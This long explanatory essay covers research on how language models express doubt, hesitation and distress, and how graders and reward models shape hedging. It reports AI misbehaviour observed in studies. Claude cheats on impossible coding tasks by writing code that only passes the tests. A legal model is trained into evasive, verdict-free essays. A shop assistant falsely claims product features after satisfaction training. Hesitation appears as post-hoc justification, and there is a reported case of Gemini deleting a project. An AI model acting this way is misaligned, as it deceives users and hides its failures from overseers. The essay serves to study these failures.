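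Both results could occur even if nobody liked the extra text. Boppana and colleagues suggest that training mainly rewards reasoning models for getting the final answer right. Staying on topic and making true statements usually help with that, but being brief or revealing an answer early doesn't, so training does little to encourage either. If they are right, the long deliberation is a by-product of training, though it may still impress users when they can see it.

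### What "wait" and "hmm" reveal

If a model can deliberate at length over a question it has already settled, its hesitations might also be for show. To test this, Boppana and colleagues had the text monitor mark every step where R1 reversed itself ("no, that's wrong"), reconsidered ("but wait") or had a sudden realisation ("oh, I see now"). They then selected the responses in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. On MMLU, 215 of R1's 522 responses qualified.

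R1 had 0.020 turning points per step in its confident responses and 0.045 in the others. GPT-OSS showed a similar pattern, with rates of 0.053 and 0.096. These rates include realisations, which aren't really signs of doubt. Without them, R1's rates are 0.016 and 0.036, so the ratio is nearly the same.

Turning points were thus 2.25 times as common per step when R1 was not consistently sure of its answer. Similarly, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues found that hedges were 2.2 times as common on wrong answers as on right ones. The two ratios measure different things, since a model can be unsure and right, but either signal should shift a reader's opinion only moderately.

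The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large changes of belief. The rates don't support this. R1's overall rate was 0.038 per step, which implies that about 28% of all steps came from the confident responses:

0.28 × 0.020 + 0.72 × 0.045 = 0.038.

The confident responses, in which the probe's confidence never fell below 90%, therefore contributed about 15% of the turning points (0.28 × 0.020 ÷ 0.038). The other group is broader than the abstract suggests, because it includes every response in which the probe's confidence was ever below 90%, even if it never changed much.

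The signal may be even weaker for someone reading the raw text. The monitor was instructed to mark only genuine changes of course, so it may have skipped many casual uses of "hmm". If those were spread evenly across confident and unconfident responses, counting them would bring the two rates closer together.

Hesitations would be stronger evidence of honesty if each one coincided with a change in the model's internal answer. This happened when R1 was asked what a line of Python code would output. It first followed the rules of Python 2, and the probe's confidence in the matching option reached 90%. At the 38th step, R1 corrected the version to Python 3, and both the text and the probe's reading moved to a different answer.

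Boppana and colleagues looked for the same pattern across all the responses and didn't find it consistently. They counted a belief shift whenever the probe's leading probability changed by 20% between consecutive steps, then looked for turning points within ten steps. On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider after a shift as at other times, but this didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, some turning points seemed to come before the shift. The results also changed a good deal with a different window or threshold.

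If hesitation sometimes comes first, it may prompt the model to recheck its answer without being an admission of doubt. A model generates each new word from everything it has written so far, so writing "wait" makes a second look more likely, and the second look may change the answer. A person checking a sum might likewise habitually say "let me just go over that again", whether or not they suspect a mistake.

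A response with many reconsiderations is somewhat more likely to come from a model that was unsure, but a single "wait" is poor evidence of what was happening inside the model at that moment.

### Doubt that follows a decision

Hesitation can also serve to justify a choice the model has already made. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied two small reasoning models deciding whether to use a software tool, such as a search for hair salons. A probe predicted the decision before the model had written any reasoning, with an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on each of two sets of tasks.

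The researchers then changed the model's decisions about using tools by altering its activations. They computed the average difference between its activations when it was about to use a tool and when it wasn't, and added or subtracted that difference while the model worked. At the strongest setting, subtracting it made Qwen3 4B abandon 49 of 100 tool calls on one set of tasks. Shifting the activations by a similar amount in an unrelated direction changed no decisions.

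One user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton. The unaltered model reasoned for five sentences and ran the search. With the push against using tools, the model's reasoning was nearly three times as long and included a "Hmm" and a concern that "Pleasanton" might need a state after it. It then told the user that the query was incomplete and that it needed more information, although the city had been enough for the unaltered model's search. The request was the same both times, so the push caused both the hesitation and the claim to lack information.

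Pushing the model in the opposite direction could remove an honest admission. When asked to play "Baby Shark" with a tool that could only change the volume, the unaltered model correctly said it couldn't. When the researchers pushed it towards using tools, it concluded that the user wanted the volume set to 100.

Two other models compared the altered and unaltered reasoning to see how common such effects were. They classified 73 of the 100 cases where Qwen3 4B was pushed against using tools the same way. In 37 of those 73, the main change was substantially more hedging or re-evaluation without any new information. Qwen3 4B still used the tool in 19 of the 37, so the extra doubt often had no effect on its decision.

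These results show that a plausible reason for doubt in the text can be an effect of the decision rather than its cause. A reader who checks only whether the stated worry makes sense could miss this, because it is reasonable to wonder whether a search needs the name of a state. The disturbances were artificial and the models were small, so the results can't show how often this happens in ordinary hesitation.

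### Distress after repeated rejection

Distress in replies makes a stronger impression on readers than "hmm" does, and researchers have to provoke it differently. Soligo and colleagues tested nine models in conversations of three to eight turns, mostly on unsolvable number puzzles. In one puzzle, the model had to get from 1/6 to 2/3 using each of three operations once (add 1/4, add 1/6, multiply by 2). The six possible orders give only 3/4, 11/12, 1 or 7/6. The other tasks included factual questions, requests for opinions and ordinary prompts from logged conversations.

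Another model rated the most negative passage in each reply from 0 to 10. An apology for "repeatedly failing" scored 1 or 2, "Why is my brain struggling?" scored 5 or 6, and a collapse into capitals and sad faces scored 9 or 10. Making many attempts did not count as distress by itself. Scores of 5 and above counted as strong negative emotion. A second judge rescored 260 replies and came within one point of the first on 78% of them, so the scale is reasonably repeatable, though both judges were language models.

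Over 70% of Gemma 27B's eight-turn conversations on the puzzles showed strong negative emotion, compared with under 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average negative-emotion score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. Gemma's outputs referred to Gemma itself and to taking deep breaths, Gemini's often used "unacceptable" and "inexcusable", Claude's rarely went beyond "ugh" and "argh", and GPT-5.2's were almost entirely technical.

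All these models failed the same puzzles, but Gemma and Gemini sounded more desperate than the others, so the distress was not a measure of that failure.

At least one of the puzzle prompts also falsely stated that someone had verified a solution. A model that relied on this claim had good reason to blame itself, so "I keep failing" was a sensible conclusion from false information. The emotional wording, however, didn't help a user decide what to do next.

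### Rejection matters more than being stuck

Soligo and colleagues also ran the experiment with the user saying "Continue" or "Okay" after each answer instead of "No, that's not right". The puzzles were the same impossible ones, but the models' distress stayed flat at about 1.7 and almost never reached 5. The escalation therefore depended on what the user said rather than on the puzzle.

That doesn't make the distress a tactic in the sense used here. A rejection is evidence of an error, so a model that receives seven of them has some reason to doubt itself more, and an honest signal of doubt could grow stronger. But the rejections in this study were scripted, and some followed even easy factual questions. After the user rejected its answers to "Who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*?", Gemma accepted the user's claim that it had failed and declared itself "incredibly frustrated" with its repeated errors.

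An assistant's displays of distress may have little to do with its candour. In one conversation about something called the "De Monsa rule", the smaller Gemma 12B apologised for its "simply unacceptable" performance and then, in the same reply, described the rule as part of United States copyright law. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sounded far less humble but told the user about its limit, replying that it wouldn't invent an answer and had already said several times that it didn't know what the rule was. Grok 4.1 also found no trace of the rule.

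In one of its most negative replies to a puzzle, GPT-5.2 said it should stop pretending to have a solution, then explained that its earlier attempts had broken the rules or contained arithmetic errors. The judge scored this reply 4, below the threshold for strong emotion. A user could check each of those faults, unlike a declaration of despair.

A further experiment kept the rejections but hid the model's own earlier replies from it. By the fifth turn, only about 14% of replies to the puzzles showed strong emotion, compared with about 80% in the full conversations. Much of the intensity of the distress therefore came from the model continuing the tone of its earlier replies, as a base model continues any document it is given.

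This may help explain the Gemini episodes of August 2025, which Google blamed on a looping bug. Such a loop could start with one self-critical sentence and grow as the model read back its own words. But Soligo and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash could be severely self-critical without falling into incoherent repetition, so a bug that only repeated text would not explain the tone. The episodes also had practical consequences, and the paper cites a press report of Gemini "deleting the entire project" after an apparent crisis of self-worth.

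### What training contributed

Post-training raised distress in Gemma and lowered it in Qwen and OLMo. Gemma's base version was not always the most distressed of the three. When the base versions continued emotional replies to ordinary text questions, OLMo showed strong emotion 14% of the time, Gemma 8% and Qwen 5%, yet OLMo was one of the calmest after post-training. This makes it hard to blame Gemma's distress on its pretraining text.

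The comparison is limited because all the partly written replies came from Gemma. The researchers had Claude paraphrase them to remove Gemma's style, but the situations were still ones in which Gemma had shown distress. The researchers also had no access to Google's post-training data, so they couldn't identify which part of it increased the distress.

Attempts to reduce the display show how sensitive it is to the training method. Reassuring Gemma in the prompt, for example by saying that proving a puzzle impossible would also be a win, lowered its average score from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of its replies still showed strong emotion. Training it to imitate 650 calm replies didn't help, and one version made things slightly worse, perhaps because it produced longer replies with more room for emotional language.

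Direct preference optimisation worked much better. Each of the 280 preference pairs contrasted a calm reply to a number puzzle with a distressed one, yet the training nearly eliminated strong distress in other conversations too, with no loss of ability. If the distress had mainly reflected a lack of ability, such a large drop should have required Gemma to improve at something, or at least to attempt less.

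Calm replies could still admit failure. In one preferred reply, Gemma said it was "clearly still struggling", checked its earlier solution line by line and found that it came to 139 instead of 156. This is a better admission than a general apology, but it was incomplete because Gemma called the fault a simple addition error and missed that it had also used a 2, which wasn't one of the allowed numbers. The study measured how distressed the replies sounded, but not whether the model admitted its failures as often or as accurately after the training.

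The calm replies may also have taught Gemma to praise users for being persistent, which is at least as plausible an engagement tactic as despair. Several of them thank or praise the user for challenging the model, and one of the trained model's own replies began "You are relentless, and I appreciate that!" A few examples can't establish a trend, but a developer who removes one habit of speech should check what replaces it.

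Neither Boppana and colleagues nor Soligo and colleagues show that engagement caused the displays they studied. Boppana and colleagues did not examine how users or judges reacted. Soligo and colleagues showed that preference training can nearly eliminate distress, so such training could plausibly have created it too. But nobody outside Google knows whether its judges preferred contrite replies, or whether the habit came from example answers, an excessive reward for politeness, or something else.

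### Whether calmer words hide the same state

Training a model to sound calm might change only its words. If an internal state had been causing the distress, it could still affect the model's behaviour, but users and developers would lose the visible warning. Soligo and colleagues raise this worry about their own fix and offer two pieces of evidence against it in Gemma.

The first concerns which layers of the network the training had to change. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and the last ones are closest to the choice of words. Training only the layers from 40 onwards did little to reduce distress, while training only layers 30 to 35 worked almost as well as training all of them. If the training had merely taught Gemma to avoid certain words, changing the last layers would probably have been enough.

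The second came from reading emotion in the middle layers. The researchers sorted about 1,200 words from Gemma's vocabulary into six basic emotions and measured how strongly the activations favoured each group, compared with ordinary conversations. In one frustrated conversation, the original Gemma's anger reading averaged 0.6 standard deviations above normal by the end of the first turn. When the calmer version processed the same text, its readings for negative emotions never rose more than 0.2 above normal, so the drop was not due to calmer wording.

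Both results count against a purely cosmetic change, but neither rules out a hidden state. A model might plan the tone of its reply in the middle layers, so training there could still affect only expression. A method built from emotion words could also miss a state that isn't closely connected with those words. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has an independent record of a model's emotions to check such readings against. They also found that the fix has limits, since the calmer Gemma continued with strong emotion 38% of the time when started near the end of an extremely distressed reply.

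Later work on Claude makes the worry more concrete. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, and extracted a pattern of activations for each emotion. Adding one of these patterns made Claude act more as a person with that emotion might, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The researchers call these effects "functional emotions" and do not claim that Claude feels anything.

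They tested the patterns on programming tasks that, like the number puzzles, had no legitimate solution. Claude could either admit this or cheat by writing code that passed the tests without doing the job. As they moved from subtracting the "desperate" pattern to adding it, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%.

One task required Claude to add up a long list of numbers faster than Python could manage. In an unaltered run, Claude tried several approaches and then reported that the time limit was probably too strict, an honest admission that correctly blamed the time limit. When the researchers added the desperation pattern, Claude always cheated, using a formula that would give wrong totals for many other lists, yet its text showed no sign of desperation. When they instead subtracted the "calm" pattern, Claude also cheated, but this time it wrote "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT."

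The same bad behaviour can therefore come with or without a dramatic display, so a composed reply is not evidence that nothing is wrong inside the model. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that penalising emotional language may teach models to conceal what drives their behaviour, and that this concealment could spread to other kinds of dishonesty. Their experiment shows that desperation could influence a model without leaving a trace in its words. They created the desperation artificially, so the experiment doesn't show that training has taught Claude to conceal what drives its behaviour.

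Post-training also strengthened Claude's restrained emotional patterns, such as "brooding" and "gloomy", and weakened outwardly expressive ones, such as "playful" and "spiteful". The shift was similar for neutral and upsetting questions. A developer can therefore change the general emotional tone of a model's replies without tying that tone more closely to how well the model is doing.

Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the patterns for "unsettled" and "paranoid" became active during the sort of hesitation that Boppana and colleagues studied, when Claude checked an answer over and over and wrote "I keep second-guessing myself". This activity can't by itself show that Claude was sincerely reporting its own state, because the patterns mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the words the model is about to produce, whether that emotion belongs to the assistant, a user or a fictional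 character. A model writing anxious dialogue for a character in a novel would activate some of the same patterns.

A rarer behaviour offers a somewhat better test, because it begins with an identifiable mistake. In "answer thrashing", a model gives a wrong answer, notices that something is wrong and can't immediately correct it. Anthropic describes this in the model welfare section of the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, its report on tests of that model. According to *Answer Thrashing*, a summary of the system card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, readings of negative emotion rose when that model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while it struggled and fell when it recovered. The readings were averages over only 40 episodes, and the behaviour occurred in about 0.01% of transcripts. If the summary is accurate, the internal state rose and fell with a real difficulty, unlike Gemma's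 despair, which grew while the puzzle stayed the same.

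## How graders punish or reward admitted doubt

Nobody outside Google can check whether its judges preferred Gemma's contrite replies, but researchers have measured how other graders respond to doubt. A grader may be a human annotator, a reward model, another language model, or a program that checks answers against an answer key. Some graders penalise doubt even when it is justified, while training with others has made models vague.

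### Annotators prefer plain statements

Zhou and colleagues put exam questions to nine models that were public in 2023, including versions of GPT, Claude and LLaMA-2. With no special instructions, only 5% of the answers contained wording about certainty. When the researchers asked for such wording or for step-by-step reasoning, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt. The confident answers were right 53% of the time and the doubtful ones 32%, so the doubt was informative.

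They then looked for the stage of training that made the models sound so sure. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and the version trained on example answers expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the version with preference training expressed certainty more often than doubt.

An openly available reward model was strongly biased towards plain statements. For questions about capital cities, it gave them an average score of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for statements of certainty and −1.86 for statements of doubt. Zhou and colleagues also examined the human choices used to train that model. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the texts that annotators rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so annotators preferred answers that expressed neither. But readers rely on a plain statement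 about as much as on a confident one, so this preference still pushes a model towards sounding sure.

The annotators' bias against doubtful answers was small, and they may have rejected some of those answers for being wrong rather than for their wording, since doubtful answers are wrong more often. The reward model's bias was much larger. By the usual formula for reward models, its gap of 5.89 between plain and doubtful statements implies that judges would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time. The annotators' choices were far less one-sided. Short replies about capitals may differ from the reward model's training texts, which could explain some of the exaggeration. But a model in training still responds to the reward model's scores, not to the annotators' weaker preference.

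*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes the likely result as a form of reward hacking, in which a model gains reward by sounding confident and fluent rather than being accurate.

This bias favours errors that users recover from more slowly. In another version of their trivia game, Zhou and colleagues had people play 50 rounds with an AI agent and told them after each round how they had done. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and got nothing for looking the answer up. When the agent's wording always matched its accuracy, players made the right decision 97% of the time.

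Another group used an agent that gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. They made the right decision in 76% of those rounds and in only 86% of the remaining 30, although the agent's wording was fully reliable by then. A third group used an agent that instead hedged on five right answers. They made the right decision in 66% of the first 20 rounds and 98% of the rest. Each group had only 25 people, and all the questions were about capitals, but the result suggests that a few false hedges do less lasting damage than a few false claims of certainty.

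### Automated judges and the missing answer key

Developers increasingly use language models as judges because they are cheaper than people. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five such judges. The researchers took answers that people had marked right or wrong and used GPT-4o to add a hedge to each. They gave every judge the question, the correct answer and the reply, and asked whether the reply was correct. The table shows the results for answers originally written by GPT-4.

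| Judge | Right answers accepted, plain | Right answers accepted, hedged | Wrong answers rejected, plain | Wrong answers rejected, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |

Llama 3 8B was more likely to reject any answer that contained a hedge, whether it was right or wrong. It therefore caught many more wrong answers, but it also rejected more than half of the right ones. GPT-4 Turbo was the exception and became slightly more lenient toward hedged answers. GPT-4o, though newer, was much more biased on these questions, so newer judges are not always fairer.

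This study's best-known result comes from a test in which Llama 3 70B compared replies from a stronger and a weaker GPT model without an answer key. Both replies, one or neither might be correct. Llama preferred the stronger model's replies 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to them.

Hedges had little effect when the same judge was given the correct answer. It accepted 3 percentage points fewer of GPT-4's right answers. In an intermediate test, the judge was told only that exactly one of two replies was correct, and a hedge on the correct reply lowered the judge's success rate from 88.5% to 72.0%. The penalty for a hedge therefore grew from 3 points to 16.5 and then to 36 as the judge had less information. The three tests used different tasks and measures, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the pattern makes sense. A judge that can't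 verify an answer may treat the writer's confidence as evidence, and when both answers are right, it has little to compare except style.

Some of these penalties may be justified. One of the altered replies in the study reads, "I'm not sure, but the first prime number that comes after 50 is 53." A reader could reasonably prefer the same answer without the hedge. GPT-4o had added the hedges without regard to how sure the original model was, so the hedges that judges penalized were often false modesty. Such judgments do harm when a model learns from them to leave out warranted hedges too.

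Human judges with an answer key showed almost no bias. Their verdicts were accurate 87.3% of the time on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones, although the test covered only 100 examples. This doesn't contradict what Zhou and colleagues found, because their annotators were choosing the better of two texts, often without an answer key, so tone could influence them much more.

### Exams that give nothing for "I don't know"

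Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that ordinary exam marking is enough to discourage admissions of ignorance, even if the grader doesn't dislike them. A revised version of the argument appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If a model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns on average

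*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.

When a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, guessing never scores lower than "I don't know", and it scores higher on average if the guess has any chance of being right. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday, which is right about once in 365 attempts, has a higher average score. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

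The effect on a whole exam can be large. If two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly, the one that admits ignorance scores 60. The one that guesses scores about 70 and gives about 30 wrong answers. A leaderboard that reports only accuracy would rank the guesser higher, and a developer who chose between versions by that score would keep the guesser.

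The remedy is to charge for wrong answers. If an error costs *c* points and "I don't know" still earns 0, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *c*.

To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence *t*, set this to 0 at *p* = *t* and solve for the penalty:

*c* = *t* ÷ (1 − *t*).

For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. The 2025 paper prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3. A model that is 80% sure should answer, because it expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. One that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and should say "I don't know". On the imaginary exam, the honest model still scores 60, while the guesser falls to 70 − 30 × 3 = −20.

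Some human exams, including India's engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers, but most AI benchmarks don't. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including tests of graduate science, mathematics and software repair. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies on a 10-point scale, and the rubric may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

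Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the confidence threshold in the instructions. If it is hidden, a harsh penalty for errors favors cautious models and a mild one favors bold models, so developers would argue over which penalty is fair. If it is stated, the best policy at every threshold is to answer only when confidence exceeds it. The threshold also determines what "I don't know" means. At *t* = 0.9, where an error loses 9 points, a model that is 85% sure should decline to answer. That may be right for a question about a drug dose, but in a pub quiz it would withhold a good answer.

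The argument shows that the incentive favors guessing, but not how much of today's guessing it explains. Companies also train on other rewards, and Kalai and colleagues cite work in which preference training reduced some false statements, such as common misconceptions. Announcing a penalty may not be enough, because a model has to use its confidence to decide whether to answer, and the finding that *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* cites suggests that models often don't. Rewards based on proper scoring rules score the stated confidence directly, so no one has to choose a threshold.

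The argument also applies more to abstaining than to hedging. A grading program that checks only for the right name gives "I think it's Nouakchott" the same mark as "It's Nouakchott". Training with that program would discourage "I don't know" but would not directly affect the use of "I think". Hedges around an answer could then remain or disappear for unrelated reasons, such as a limit on length.

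### Rewards that favour not committing

Some graders have the opposite flaw and give full marks to text that never reaches an answer. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward depended only on how many cases the response cited, how much legal jargon it used and how long it was, so a wrong or missing answer did not lower the score.

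The model had instructions to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". It did so on 90.0% of 320 test questions before training and on 10.9% afterwards. Its overall accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, because a missing answer counted as a failure. Its average response grew from 107 to 193 words and cited about ten times as many cases. When the trained model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training. The 65.7% figure is based on only about 35 answers, so it is weak evidence that the model had kept its legal ability.

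Sahoo and Shenk give a short proof that never answering is an optimal policy under this reward. If a model can write equally long and jargon-filled text with or without a verdict, leaving out the verdict doesn't lower its reward. Sometimes it raises the reward, because a model that gives verdicts will occasionally write just "Answer: Yes", which is very short and has no citations. But the same assumptions imply that a long essay gets the same reward with or without a verdict, so the proof shows only that the reward permits evasion, not that it favours evasion over an equally long response with an answer.

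A length limit may explain some or all of the result. The researchers cut off every response at 256 tokens (word fragments). The reward kept rising beyond that length, so the model learned to fill the space, and an answer placed last would have been cut off. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from a learned reluctance to commit to an answer, and suggest testing the trained model with a higher limit. They also trained only one model, once. Under either explanation, the model may not have admitted any doubt. A reader would have seen an authoritative essay with no conclusion, which hides a limit.

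Even with a modest penalty for errors, answering would have scored better than not answering here. Sahoo and Shenk recorded a separate score, not used for training, that gave 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. By the formula for *c*, that sets the threshold for answering at 50%. The original model was right 55.6% of the time when it answered, slightly above the threshold. However, they estimate that a correct one-line answer could compete with the padded essays only if correctness earned about 2 points on the scale of their surface-based reward.

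*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trained a model to write long descriptions of images, deals with hedging more directly. A judge, Gemini 3 Pro, compared each description with a reference description, checked the differences against the image and counted the errors. A model can lower its error count by writing "possibly a dog" or "a dog or a fox", because a vague claim is harder to mark as false. The researchers treated this as reward hacking. They told the judge to count a hedge as an error when the image was clear, and they cut the reward further when a description exceeded a small allowance for phrases such as "might be".

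When the second measure was removed, the rate of hedging phrases rose from 0.89 to 1.75 per 100 words, or from about two to more than four in a 250-word description. This compares two trained models, so it doesn't show how far training had raised hedging above its starting level. Counting phrases also doesn't separate evasive hedges from honest ones. A model describing a blurred photograph could have good reason to exceed its allowance, and it would lose reward for doing so.

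The same study found that a grader can encourage caution by overlooking omissions. When the judge gave each description a single overall mark, the model's descriptions became much shorter, with fewer false claims but more omissions. Omissions are hard to notice. Counts from two judges, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, correlated moderately for false claims (a rank correlation of 0.54) but less for missing facts (0.33). In the same model's output, the Gemini judge found 0.80 missing facts per image with a reference description but only 0.44 without one. A model that says less to such a grader avoids penalties for errors and often isn't penalized for what it leaves out.

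### Vague words in place of plain admissions

Preference training can make an assistant both vaguer and less willing to admit ignorance. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared two Llama models before and after training that rewarded user satisfaction. They divided Frankfurt's concept of bullshit into several types, including "weasel words", vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, as in "Studies suggest our product may help improve results in some cases", and "paltering", the use of true statements to mislead.

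The researchers' main test was a simulated shop, where the assistant saw product details that the customer could not. For the cheapest product, they controlled what the assistant knew about the feature the customer wanted. Llama 3 8B's behaviour changed most when this information was missing. Before training, it said it didn't know in 62.3% of these cases and claimed the product had the feature in 20.9%. After training, it admitted not knowing in 9.7% and claimed the feature in 84.5%. When it had been told that the product lacked the feature, it still claimed the feature was present in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% after.

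Liang and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to answers on multiple-choice questions. After training, its statements to customers followed those beliefs much less closely, so the training had not simply confused the model about the facts.

Over the same training, weasel words became 26.8% more frequent in the shop. They also rose by about 10% on a separate set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant, and by a similar amount on political questions. Customers' evaluations improved too, and more than 80% of responses got the top rating. The model wrote "may" and "some" more often but said "I don't know" far less often. Anyone measuring humility by counting qualifiers would have concluded that training made the model humbler.

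A seller who says "I don't know whether this phone supports 5G" gives the customer a reason to look elsewhere. A vague hedge such as "This phone may offer excellent connectivity in many areas" gives no such reason and is hard to prove false. A grader who rates the conversation before the phone arrives would probably prefer the hedge, since nothing has gone wrong yet.

The counts of weasel words are less reliable than the figures for admitted ignorance because a language model did the labelling, and the human raters who checked its work barely agreed with one another about what belonged in each category. The automated labels matched the raters' majority view in 70% to 90% of cases, though. After training, weasel words had no measurable effect on how good customers' purchases were, while paltering did almost twice as much harm as before.

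### What a grader has to notice

A simple calculation shows how these results can fit together. Suppose a hedge always costs an answer *h* points because the grader dislikes it, but saves *s* points if the grader catches an error, because a hedged mistake looks less bad than a confident one. Let *e* be the chance that the answer is wrong and *d* the chance that the grader would notice. Hedging then raises the expected reward only if

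*e* × *d* × *s* > *h*.

Suppose a grader deducts 0.1 points for any hedge, but deducts 0.5 points less for an error it catches if the answer was hedged. If the grader catches every error, hedging raises the model's expected score when the answer has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. If it catches half of them, that threshold rises to 40%. If it catches only a fifth, the threshold reaches 100%, so hedging never raises the expected score.

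Annotators without an answer key are close to that last case. They can see the hedge but often not the error, so their ratings mostly reflect their dislike of hedges. The captioning judge, which checked claims against the image, is closer to the opposite case. Without a penalty for vagueness, *h* was small, so hedging could raise the model's score even when it was nearly sure. Adding the penalty raised *h*. Human judges who had an answer key and only marked answers right or wrong barely rewarded or penalized hedges.

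Some dislike of hedges is useful in a grader. If *h* were 0 and the grader caught any errors at all, the model would do best to hedge every answer that might be wrong, which is nearly every answer, and users would learn nothing from its hedges. A small penalty makes hedging worthwhile only when the risk of error is high enough, much as the cost of education in Spence's example separates the abler workers from the rest. But the right penalty depends on how many errors the grader catches, which differs between subjects. A fixed penalty could suit arithmetic, where errors are easy to find, but suppress nearly every hedge about medieval history.

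This evidence counts against the popular explanation that assistants act humble because raters like humility. Raters would have to prefer a humble answer to a similar one without the humility, but the annotators in Zhou and colleagues' data slightly preferred the answer without it, and most of the automated judges did so more strongly. Exam scoring gives no credit for admitting ignorance, and training for satisfaction nearly eliminated such admissions in the simulated shop. If an assistant trained under such graders still says "I don't know", their approval is probably not the reason.

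The explanation is more plausible for other kinds of modesty. Vague qualifiers increased along with customers' ratings in the shop, though that doesn't prove the customers liked the qualifiers themselves. Lambert's list of signs of over-optimisation in early chat models includes hedging and over-apologising, which suggests some reward favoured them. Companies can also instruct annotators to prefer expressions of doubt, but few publish those instructions. Most of the evidence on judges comes from models and datasets from 2024 or earlier, so it can't settle what the graders behind the newest assistants prefer.

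How users should interpret a hedge therefore depends on the grader. If training penalised hedges, the ones that remain are more likely to mark serious doubt, because the model would have learned to leave out milder doubts. But the same training makes an unhedged answer less reassuring, since the model could be nearly certain or have doubts just too mild to mention. The hedges that Sadi and colleagues counted fit this pattern, since hedged answers were more likely to be wrong, but many unhedged answers were wrong too.

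## Training models to state doubt accurately

If graders determine which expressions of doubt remain after training, a developer can try to build a grader that rewards accurate doubt. Researchers have tested several such rewards since 2025, mostly on small models and on questions with an answer key.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It has five core values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model that gives a correct answer but misstates how uncertain it is would therefore fall short of this value.

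The Spec also criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" from users, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But the revision drops most detailed style rules and lets style adapt to what people prefer. Hedges are partly a matter of style, so a model that adapts to a user who likes confident answers could drop a hedge the user needs, unless it is trained to treat hedges as a matter of honesty.

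Anthropic's equivalent document is its constitution for Claude. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should acknowledge uncertainty when relevant and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, which rules out false modesty as well as bluster. Claude should also be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging. Mowshowitz sees a difference in approach, with the Spec setting rules of action and the constitution emphasising character. Their guidance on expressing doubt is much the same, though.

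Neither document shows how a model behaves. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German news report, quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". OpenAI says it is exploring new training methods and will share results later.

### Why a scoring rule rewards honest confidence

Suppose a model gives an answer and states its confidence *q*, from 0 to 1. It earns 1 point if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the squared gap between *q* and the result. That gives

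1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer, and −*q*² for a wrong one.

If the answer's true chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward is

*p* × [1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*) × *q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

Only the last term depends on the model's stated confidence, and it is smallest when *q* = *p*. Honest confidence therefore receives the highest reward, *p*², and any misstatement reduces the reward by the square of its size. The table shows the rewards for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

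| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

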